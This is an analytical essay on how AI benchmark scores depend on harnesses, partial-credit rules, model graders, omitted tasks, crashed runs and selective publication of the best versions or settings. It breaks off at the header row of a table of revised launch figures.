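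In that run, reasoning effort was set to none, so there should have been little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 61 points. Better handling of the long history presumably accounts for much of that gain, but only testing each adapter feature separately could confirm it.

In the Standard column, Astra oddly scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. One possible explanation is that a model without hidden reasoning does its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. At low effort, some of that thinking would have moved into the hidden part, which the harness discarded, and this loss could have outweighed the benefit of the extra reasoning.

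Much of the gap came from games that Astra didn't finish in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level in both harnesses, and that on those it used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.66 times as fast with the adapter. With 55 games and six effort levels, there were 330 combinations in all. Astra scored close to 100% throughout with the adapter, so if the 167 come from these runs, it finished only about half of the 330 combinations in the Standard harness.

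Small differences within the adapter column mean very little. The foundation's policy is to score a single run rather than average several, and the 1.3 points between 99.9% and 98.6% are less than three quarters of what one game adds to the score. The same policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every run in the table exceeded the cap, the cheapest by more than $7,000.

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) adds that in the max-effort adapter run, Astra beat the median human on 96% of the levels it finished, with 51.7% fewer moves on average. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, described this as "effectively reaching human parity". If anything, that understates the result, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. These comparisons apply only to Astra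 with the adapter. The foundation also said that it was not claiming artificial general intelligence, because the games are bounded and predictable in ways that most real problems are not.

### 99.9% against 7.8%

OpenAI's launch announcement put Astra's 99.9% in a table beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra had run in OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". Sol's figure was the leaderboard score, which OpenAI had criticised in July because it was measured without those settings.

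The comparison spread without the footnote. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. Others were more careful. Simon Willison, for example, gave both of Astra's scores and their costs on his weblog.

In the Standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 55 points, 62.7% to 7.8%. The published comparison shows a lead of 92 points, about 40% of which comes from the change of harness. The two models can't be compared with the adapter on both sides because the leaderboard has no such score for Sol. If Sol's 38.3% on the public games were roughly right for the semi-private ones, Astra would lead by about 62 points. Astra is far ahead under either rule, so OpenAI could have shown its lead without mixing them.

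TNW's title nevertheless goes too far in the other direction, because most of the improvement came from the model. With the same two settings, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol scored 38.3%. The harness can't explain that gap, and although the games were different, a gap that large is hard to attribute to them alone.

The table resembles the American list of victories, which combines credits by British and American standards. Both sources disclose the difference, but a reader who looks only at the numbers will miss it. Unlike the Air Service, which had only one set of fights for each squadron, the foundation could run Astra under both rules.

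### The leader in each column

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapter in November, the first model to do so, and scored 70.3% in the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the Standard harness that month, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The foundation released its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports them with a slightly higher Standard score for Fable, 81.2%. It is unclear whether the difference comes from a new run, another effort level or a correction, but Fable has the highest Standard score with either figure.

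Fable appears to have an adapter score too. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model, and Fable's is 97.72%, far too high for a Standard score. The page lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, which matches the adapter score Faisal reports for it. The page evidently uses the adapter score where one exists.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
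| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (inferred) | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable leads the first column and GPT-6.2 Astra leads the second, but the first deserves more weight in deciding which model is best. Fable's 11-point lead in the Standard harness is equivalent to about six of the 55 games, while GPT-6.2's lead with the adapter is equivalent to little more than one. With the adapter, all four models score within 2.5 points of one another and so close to the maximum that the column can hardly rank them. The scoring rule makes ranking them even harder, because a model that takes half as many actions as a human gets no more credit than one that takes a tenth fewer.

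Because scores cannot exceed 100%, Fable could have gained at most 18.8 points from an adapter and Argon 50.2. Each gained most of the points available to it, so Argon's larger gain is weak evidence that Google's adapter is better than Anthropic's. The gain does show that Argon can play these games very well, which was not apparent from its score of 49.8% without an adapter.

The results page has the same weakness as OpenAI's table. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in one column, although the foundation says in its policy that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions" and that it will report them separately. If someone plots that column by date, part of the jump in September will come from the change of harness.

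The December results include a third kind of score, from the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score. Competition scores belong in neither column because competitors build their systems for this benchmark, run them offline, and play a different set of private games.

### One harness for everyone or one for each developer

The foundation originally argued for a single plain harness on the grounds that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need special preparation for a new task. People who came to its testing centre solved the games without any. Scores from a harness full of hints would measure the ingenuity of the person who wrote it.

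The technical report supports this with an experiment. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness, so the skill that the researchers had built into the software did not carry over to every unfamiliar game.

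This is good evidence against harnesses tuned to the benchmark, but not against OpenAI's two settings, which supply no strategy for the games. Astra scored nearly 100% with them on games it had not seen. Chollet's distinction between general features and custom software therefore seems right, though it may be hard to apply. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, and somebody would have to judge whether the harness's methods were general enough to count.

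The comparison with people is the best argument for the adapter. The foundation says it tries to test humans and AI by the same procedure. Unlike a human player, however, a model in the Standard harness does not keep its reasoning from one move to the next unless it has written it down. OpenAI also trains its models to rely on private reasoning that stays in the conversation, and the models work that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. A company deciding whether to use Astra learns more from the 99.9% score than from the 62.7% score if it will use the same settings.

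On the other hand, a person who had to pass notes to himself could probably still play these games, and the ability to record what matters is useful because long projects often outlast any model's memory. The Standard harness tests this skill, and Fable's lead there may well be real and valuable. But the Standard column doesn't measure reasoning alone. Every model gets the same software, but that software puts models trained to keep their thoughts in the hidden part at a greater disadvantage than models that write them out.

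The adapter has a different problem, which is that each developer supplies its own. A difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable in that column could therefore come from the models, from OpenAI's and Anthropic's memory software, or from both, and outsiders can't inspect the hidden state to find out. The scores are a fair comparison of the two products but may not be a fair comparison of the models themselves.

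The foundation could run every model in the same harness without discarding the model's history. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for research papers in the 2026 contest by giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search by writing code. A shared harness of this kind would favour models that search well, just as the present one favours models that take good notes, but it would remove OpenAI's main objection.

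The foundation publishes replays of each run, so a researcher with the human baselines could recalculate a published score with a different formula, such as one without the squaring. A score under a different harness requires a new run, as on other benchmarks. Sol's missing figure would require a run on the 55 semi-private games, which only the foundation can arrange.

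## Partial credit and the definition of success

A model can score 40% on an ARC-AGI-3 game that it never finishes, because the scoring formula gives credit for each completed level. Many other benchmarks would give the same result zero. Benchmark designers have to decide how much credit an unfinished or imperfect result gets, and they usually do so in one of four ways.

All-or-nothing scoring gives a task 1 if the result meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. With points per step, the designer divides the task into checkpoints and gives credit for each one the model reaches. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a person or a second model checks the result against each one. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the model's code and check how it behaves. Evaluators usually count the task as solved if every test passes, using the tests in place of a direct judgement of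 whether the code is correct.

Designers also combine these methods. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models as agents in simulated banks. For most tasks, the score is the sum of weighted criteria, but it drops to zero if the agent breaks a mandatory rule, such as waiting for approval before making a payment.

### Full and partial credit for the same work

Let q be a task's score, from 0 to 1, and N the number of tasks. The two averages are

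partial-credit score = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N) / N

full-credit score = (number of tasks with q = 1) / N

If a model attempts each task several times, the tester first averages over the attempts. Suppose model A finishes two of four tasks and completes no steps of the other two, while model B completes 80% of the steps on every task.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 100% | 80% |
| Task 2 | 100% | 80% |
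| Task 3 | 0% | 80% |
| Task 4 | 0% | 80% |
| Full-credit score | 50% | 0% |
| Partial-credit score | 50% | 80% |

Model A leads model B by 50 points when only completed tasks count, but trails it by 30 when partial credit is given. Which model is more useful depends on the steps B missed. If a person can add them in a minute, B has saved more work than A. If they include sending the payment, B has prepared four payments without making any of them.

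Partial credit can be calculated in several ways. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research a subject on the web and present the results, defines three. Suppose a task has two checkpoints, and an agent gets both steps right in the first and four of eight right in the second. The agent scores 50% if the tester counts completed checkpoints (one of two), 60% if the tester counts correct steps (six of ten), and 75% if the tester averages the scores for each checkpoint (100% and 50%). Its full-credit score is zero because it did not complete both checkpoints.

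Reversals like the one between A and B also happen with real models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives agents 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, with about 27 checkpoints each. The table shows two *OSWorld 2.0* results alongside two from Bank-World's single-turn tasks, in which the user gives the agent no further instructions.

| Benchmark and model | Full credit | Partial credit |
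|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0: Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0: GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Bank-World: Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 43.8% |
| Bank-World: Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 51.3% |

On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 somewhat resembled model B. In an analysis of one run per model, it scored zero on 19% of the tasks, and Opus 4.7 scored zero on 31%. Their partial scores are nearly equal, so Opus must have scored higher on average on the tasks where it scored above zero.

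Near misses explain the Bank-World reversal. Gemini earned partial credit on 28 of its 200 attempts and Opus 5.5 on four, with an average of about 0.9 on those attempts for both models. This partial credit adds nearly 13 points to Gemini's score and less than two to Opus's. Both columns cover the same attempts, so the reversal comes only from the change in scoring rule. Neither ranking reliably shows which model is better, because there are only 25 tasks and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

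### The case for partial credit

All-or-nothing scoring gives the same zero to an agent that does nothing and to one that misses a final check after an hour of correct work. *OSWorld 2.0* cites this as its reason for using checkpoints. None of the models compared completed any of its longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes, so all-or-nothing scores on those tasks could not rank the models or show whether a new one had come closer to finishing.

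*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) makes a similar argument about hacking challenges. An agent may identify a vulnerable service, recover a password and gain limited access without completing the challenge. A tester who wants early warning of a dangerous ability has good reason to record those steps, because a score that counts only completed challenges could stay at zero until the agent completed the whole attack.

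But a completed step is not always useful on its own. In one Bank-World task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returns and charge the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, the models deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. The customer received most of the money, but a bank would have had to find and reverse the error.

Partial scores can also make models look more alike than they are. With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on OSWorld 2.0, only about five points above GPT-5.5, but it completed 20.6% of the tasks, more than 1.5 times GPT-5.5's 13.0%. A researcher following progress on very hard tasks needs the partial score, while a company that wants finished work needs the completion rate. Developers have little excuse for publishing only one, since both come from the same runs.

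### The cybersecurity audit

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) examined how much such choices matter across the field of cybersecurity benchmarks. They ran ten models on eight benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They scored the models first by each benchmark's own rules, as far as they could reconstruct them, and then by one common set of rules.

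The common rules covered nine settings, including the wording of the prompt, the randomness and maximum length of the answer, the method of finding the final answer in the response, and the credit it earned. For 44 of the 72 combinations of benchmark and setting, the benchmarks' documentation did not give enough detail to reproduce the setting. In the common version, GPT-5.4 read each response, picked out the final answer and marked it right or wrong, with no partial credit. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models tested, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the other nine models' answers again. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and GPT-5.4 ranked first under both.

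Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Correlations between the old and new rankings ranged from −0.47 to 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. The large moves kept their direction in at least 97.7% of random resamples of the questions, so the choice of questions does not explain them.

The exception, GPT-5.4, probably belongs with the other nine. Its score on the SecEval benchmark rose from 0.3% to 82.0%, because the original limit of five tokens per answer was below the minimum its interface accepted and every request had returned an error message. Yet the audit's table shows no change in rank for GPT-5.4 on SecEval. The other models' rank changes are consistent with this only if the audit initially ranked GPT-5.4 first, using the 81.4% it scored once the limit was raised. Ranked by its original 0.3%, it started last and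 rose nine places.

The audit's clearest example of a credit rule comes from CTI-Bench, in which models must name the hacking group behind each of 50 attacks. The strict score counts only the group in the answer key. A second score, "correct+plausible", also counts related groups and other names for the right one. When Llama-3.3 answered Transparent Tribe and the key listed SideCopy, a related group, the answer earned credit only under the second score.

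| Model | Strict | Correct+plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 44% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6 | 32% | 62% |
| Gemma-4 | 20% | 26% |
| Primus-Nemotron | 16% | 32% |

Gemma-4 leads Primus-Nemotron by two questions under the strict rule but trails by three under the lenient one. The lenient score is also more generous than ordinary partial credit because it counts plausible answers in full. Llama-3.3 had 22 strictly correct answers and 13 plausible ones, which gave it 70%. With half a point for each plausible answer, it would have scored 57%. Some of the extra credit is fair, since a model that gives a group's other name has answered correctly, but the lenient score does not separate those answers from near misses.

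Even without partial credit, a score depends on what counts as a match. On RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole response had to equal the correct letter and 80.0% when its response only had to begin with that letter. The model had usually given the right letter and then kept writing.

These examples are recounts of saved answers, but on five of the audit's eight benchmarks, changes to the prompts and generation settings altered the ranking more than changes in how the software read and marked the answers. On AthenaBench, the new marking barely changed the order. Berriche and colleagues also describe strict marking as one of several defensible choices, so their common rules make the models comparable but don't establish that the new scores are the true ones.

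### When a model marks the rubric

Rubrics let benchmarks cover work with no single right answer, such as medical advice, but the score then depends on the grader. OpenAI's HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to mark answers to health questions. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports HealthBench scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with two other graders. The score was 6.9 points above OpenAI's published figure with Gemma-4-31B as the grader, and 16.3 points above it with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Newly generated answers or different settings may explain some of each gap, but they cannot explain the 9.4-point difference between the two graders, because both marked the same answers.

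No fixed correction would remove the difference between the two graders, because its size and direction vary across the benchmark. On HealthBench's hard questions, the gap grew to nearly 16 points. On another part of the benchmark, Gemma's scores were 6.4 points lower than those from OpenAI's grader. MeditronFO's developers therefore compare models only under a single grader and do not compare their scores with published ones.

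The wording of a rubric also affects scores. A response that warns only about drowsiness gets full credit on an item that requires a warning about drowsiness or nausea, but none on an item that requires both. Splitting either item in two gives the response partial credit, which lowers its score in the first case and raises it in the second. When *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) split every combined item in HealthBench Professional, six models' scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and their order stayed the same under two graders.

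Changing the grader often moves every score in the same direction. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from another developer's model family scored agents about 11.5 points higher but ranked them in the same order. When this happens, readers can trust the ranking within one table, but they can't reliably compare scores between tables that used different graders.

Rankings are less reliable when scores are close. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) studied two models with nearly equal results on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares their answers to each prompt. Repeating the test with the same judge moved the overall score by 0.5 to 1.2 points, and changing the judge moved it by up to four points, enough to reverse a narrow lead. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) checked 15 pairs of models whose order seemed predictable. The main judge ranked 12 pairs in the expected order, but only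 eight pairs kept that order under every judge.

In one Bank-World comparison, the all-or-nothing result was unexpectedly more stable than the partial-credit result. On tasks that involve conversation with a simulated employee, Opus 5.5 led Gemini by 0.538 to 0.510 on partial credit when GPT-6.1 Sol was the grader, but Gemini led by 0.571 to 0.566 when Opus itself graded the same attempts. The graders agreed on 96.4% of individual criteria. Opus had the highest full-credit score with either grader.

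### Code that passes its tests

An automatic test suite is more consistent than a rubric grader, but it checks only what its author thought to test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the gap between passing the tests and satisfying the software's maintainers. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written repairs without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

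The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR counted 68% approval as a perfect score, so a model with 34% approval received an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this allowance for strict or inconsistent reviewers, the models' adjusted scores averaged 24 points lower than their test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' repairs that passed the tests.

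Maintainers rejected some repairs for their style or for not meeting the project's coding standards, and others because they broke different code or failed to fix the fault. METR also tried a looser standard, which counted any repair that a maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The adjusted scores were still about half the test scores, so minor flaws cannot explain the whole gap.

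The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human programmers, could not revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable code. The choice of standard may affect the models' rankings as well as their scores, because GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that a project's tests may check details of one particular fix and so reject others that work. This was rare in METR's small check of repairs that had failed their tests, where maintainers judged repairs acceptable for only one of 27 faults.

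Counting a repair as a success because it passes the test suite is like giving the British "out of control" credit, because both treat a likely outcome as an achieved one. A repair that passes probably works, and an aeroplane that fell spinning into cloud had probably crashed. But a maintainer can still examine the repair years later, whereas the British could not search for the wreck.

### Recovering the full-credit score

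A partial-credit score sets only an upper limit on the full-credit score. According to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a leaderboard that collects results from many sources, OpenAI reported 62.6% with partial credit for GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0 but did not publish the share of tasks the model finished. That score is consistent with any share from zero to 62.6%. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, ran Sol separately and got almost the same partial score, 62.7%, with 27.3% of tasks finished. Given the close partial scores, the share in OpenAI's run may well be similar.

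Other systems' results cannot be used to convert between partial-credit and full-credit scores. Steel.dev lists an agent called Simular Sai at 73.0% with partial credit and 28.3% with full credit, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.9% and 32.0%. Muse Spark finished more tasks despite its lower partial-credit score, although the two developers tested their own systems and may have used different settings.

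Even the benchmark's leaderboards use different measures of success. Steel.dev ranks systems by partial credit, while Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* charts the share of tasks finished and leaves the partial score in its downloadable data. As a result, the same two runs place GPT-5.5 above Opus 4.7 on Steel.dev's leaderboard and below it on Epoch AI's.

At a minimum, a developer should publish how many attempts the model made and how many earned full credit. It is better to list the score for every attempt, provided the developer does not round 99.6% up to 100%. If the developer also publishes the verdict on each checkpoint and its weight, readers can calculate any of the other versions of partial credit. To try another grader on a task scored with a rubric, an outsider needs the model's answers, the rubric, and the original grader's name and instructions. For code, the outsider needs the model's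 repairs.

A recount from such records can still go wrong if the marking software has changed. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) re-marked 800 saved customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, under newer criteria. The verdict changed on 77 of them, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and two models swapped places in the ranking. In another set of files, the marking program tried to repeat the agents' actions without some of the tools they had used, and four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program issued warnings but still printed a score each time.

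## Failures that never reach the published score

Readers can recount only the results a developer has published. Before publication, the developer may have dropped tasks that would not run on its computers, discarded attempts that crashed, left out weaker settings or versions of the model, or withheld a whole benchmark. Dividing successes by the number of tasks, which nobody could do for an ace's fights, gives a fair score only if the failures are still counted.

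### Tasks missing from the total

OpenAI (2025) scored its models o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 23 would not run on its systems.

If a model scores s on the m tasks counted, out of N in the full benchmark, its score on all N must lie between two limits:

lowest = s × m / N

highest = (s × m + N − m) / N

A model that scores 70% on 477 of 500 tasks has solved about 334. Its score on all 500 would be between 66.8%, if it failed all 23 omitted tasks, and 71.4%, if it solved them all. With 23 of 500 tasks missing, these limits are 4.6 points apart whatever the score.

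OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) used the same 477 tasks, whereas Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* reported a score on all 500.

| Model | Tasks counted | Published score | Possible score on all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 477 | 74.9% | 71.5% to 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 500 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| o3 | 477 | 69.1% | 65.9% to 70.5% |
| o4-mini | 477 | 68.1% | 65.0% to 69.6% |

On the full benchmark, GPT-5's lead of 0.4 points over Opus 4.1 could be anything from a lead of 1.6 points to a deficit of three, depending on how many of the 23 omitted tasks it would have solved. It would have needed about 15 to tie. At its usual rate it would have solved 17, so it might well have stayed ahead by two tasks.

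The comparison between o3 and o4-mini is safer because both models were tested on the same 477 tasks. o3 solved about five more of them, and the order would change only if o4-mini solved at least that many more of the missing 23 than o3 did.

OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for omitting the tasks. Their known solutions did not reliably pass on its machines, so it was not selecting tasks that its models had failed. It also named all 23, so anyone with task-by-task results for Opus 4.1 can recalculate that model's score on the same 477 tasks. For an earlier model, GPT-4.1, OpenAI published the lower limit, 52.1%, beside the headline score of 54.6%.

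Other testers dropped different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI excludes 16 in *SWE-bench Verified* and expects the effect to be negligible. It reports that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fixed the remaining problems and used all 500 for later models. The missing tasks could therefore be run, though fixing them may have taken more engineering than a difference of a point or two seemed to justify.

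Sometimes the subset has its own name. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the "offline set" of OSWorld 2.0, the computer tasks that work without internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on this set, up from the 62.6% that OpenAI had reported for it on OSWorld 2.0. The benchmark's version had also changed, so the missing tasks may explain only part of the increase. Unlike the SWE-bench omissions, leaving out every task that needs the internet removes a whole type of office work.

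### Runs that crash

A tester can keep every task and still lose individual attempts to technical errors. An agent usually works in a container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own allowance of memory and processing power. If the agent exceeds that allowance, the software may shut the container down before the agent finishes.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how this affected Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The benchmark recommends a resource allowance for each task. Anthropic enforced it as a strict maximum, so a momentary rise in memory use could end a run, and as many as 6% of tasks failed for technical reasons. The official leaderboard's host let containers exceed their allowance briefly.

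Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from the strict allowance to no limit. It reported the errors for three of the six.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict allowance | 5.8% | (starting point) |
| Three times the allowance | 2.1% | about 2 points, within chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points |

Fewer crashes cannot explain the whole gain. Errors fell by 5.3 points, so preventing them could have raised the score by at most 5.3, and Anthropic found that most of the tasks that crashed under the strict allowance would have failed anyway. Between three times the allowance and no limit, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the score rose by almost four. At that stage, the extra memory was helping the agent solve tasks it could not have solved before.

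One task, for example, requires the agent to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, which works with plenty of memory but crashes a small container before the agent has written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and finish within the memory limit. The size of the limit therefore affects whether the task favours models that use few resources or models that make good use of large ones.

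The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than three points until they know both models had the same resources. That threshold suits Terminal-Bench, but it may be too cautious for benchmarks that need little memory.

A tester also needs a rule for the runs that still crash. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 60, fails 34, and crashes on 6.

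| Rule for crashed runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Exclude | 60 / 94 | 63.8% |
| Repeat until they finish | 60 to 66 / 100 | 60% to 66% |

Excluding the six runs has the same effect as assuming the model would have solved 63.8% of them, its success rate on the rest. Anthropic's results suggest this rate is too high when the crashes come from memory limits, because agents may be more likely to run out of memory when they are struggling with a task.

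The best rule depends on the cause of the crash. If a network fails, the tester should repeat the run, because the model did not cause the crash. If an agent fills its memory with software it did not need, it is fair to count the run as a failure, provided every model had the same amount of memory. The tester should also decide what counts as a technical error before seeing which runs succeeded. A tester who looks for errors only among the failures, and repeats those runs, gives the model second attempts at tasks it failed, which moves the score from pass@1 towards pass@2.

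Epoch AI treats errors differently depending on what it is evaluating. When it compared the companies that host open models, it retried each question up to three times and counted any remaining error as a failure, because a customer of an unreliable host would have received no answer. On its own benchmarking hub, which evaluates the models themselves, it clears the errors before publishing a score, except in "pathological cases".

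An excluded run, like a "probable" victory under the French rules, is left out of the count. But unlike omitting a probable from a pilot's total, omitting a crashed run can raise a model's score, because the score is then calculated over fewer tasks.

If the logs mark which runs crashed, anyone can recalculate the score with those runs counted as failures or left out. Calculating the score with the crashed runs repeated requires new runs.

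### The best of many noisy results

A developer often has several versions of a model near the end of training and can test each at several settings. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will usually be too high, just like the best score from several runs of one model.

Each measured score is the version's true level plus an error due to chance. The errors average zero over all the versions, but the version with the highest score probably has a positive error. If the versions are equally good, only luck determines which one scores highest. The table shows how far the highest score is expected to exceed the true level, assuming independent and normally distributed errors.

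| Equal versions tested | Expected excess of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors |
| 6 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, the highest score will on average be three points too high.

Real versions are not equally good, so choosing the highest score also tends to find a better model. If the true levels have variance T and the errors have variance E, and both are normally distributed, then

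share of the excess due to luck = E / (T + E)

For example, if the true levels and the errors both have a standard deviation of ten points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 14.1. The best of 27 versions will then score about 28 points above the average version. Half of that lead is real and half is error, so a fresh test of the chosen version would be expected to show a lead of about 14 points.

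### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about such selection concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 17 points should win about 52.4% of their contests, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%.

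For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million contests. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the arena between January and March 2025 to identify unreleased models that companies were testing under false names. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had tested ten. The conference version of the paper adds that the company with 27 private versions made one model public, which ranked second.

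Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. As an experiment, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies agreed within their margins of error, which is correct. Each score had a 95% margin of about 21 points, so its standard error was about 11, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. But the reply does not answer the objection to selective publication, because a company that is allowed to publish either score will choose the higher one, 1069.

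The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests many versions and keeps the best, but their paper is inconsistent about the gain. It gives about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The first figure would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

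If the 50 versions are equally good, the arena's estimate implies a standard error of about five points, so the best of 27 would gain about ten. With the larger errors in Cohere's experiment, it would gain about 20. Luck alone therefore probably adds between ten and 20 points, far less than 100 but enough to pass several models where the ranking is crowded. Any larger gain has to come from real differences between versions, and LMArena reasonably says that helping companies find their best model is good.

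Singh and colleagues also called private testing an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. The arena had announced anonymous testing in March 2024, and Willison (2024) quoted the rule that April. The practice was therefore public, but its scale was not obvious from the policy, because the quoted rule did not mention testing many versions at once. In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every company could do so. By the time of LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, the site had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with a little over 400 public ones.

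Separately, the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The arena added the public version to the site and changed its policies. Even a score from thousands of fresh votes would have been misleading, because nobody could download the model that earned it.

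Singh and colleagues asked the arena to publish every private result and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither rule. Companies can still test several versions, receive the results privately, and withdraw a version before its score has settled, but they cannot stop the test of a model that is already public.

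Other rules have changed. LMArena said in its 2025 reply that it planned to label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if more than ten versions had been tested in parallel. The current policy marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes after release. A company that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The arena also keeps a public list of retired models, which the researchers had also requested, and records changes to its methods in its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

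Collecting fresh votes reruns the test, but this removes the bias completely only if the final score excludes the old votes. If the arena pooled 3,000 votes from the private test with 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the original bias would remain, so an initial excess of 11 points would fall to about seven.

### The maximum at any effort

OpenAI made a similar selection in the launch table for GPT-6 Astra. Below the table, it states that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Customers choose the effort setting based on how much time and money they want to spend. OpenAI took the highest score on each benchmark separately, so the figures in Astra's column may come from several settings.

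The highest effort setting does not always score best. On ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory settings, Astra did slightly better at high effort than at max. If true performance were equal at six settings, the best of the six scores would be expected to overstate it by 1.27 standard errors, or about 2.5 points on a benchmark with a standard error of two points.

OpenAI's rule is a defensible way to report the best score a customer can get by trying every setting, but it is less useful to someone who will pick one setting and keep it. It also makes comparisons with other companies doubtful, since some of their scores may come from a single setting. For example, ARC Prize had time to test Claude Opus 5 at only one setting. Readers could correct for this if OpenAI published the score at every effort level, as ARC Prize did for Astra.

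### Astra's scores after launch

OpenAI also changed some of the figures after publishing them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement from 3 September with the next day's version. The last column below comes from a later version of the page.

| Figure | First version | Changed to | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
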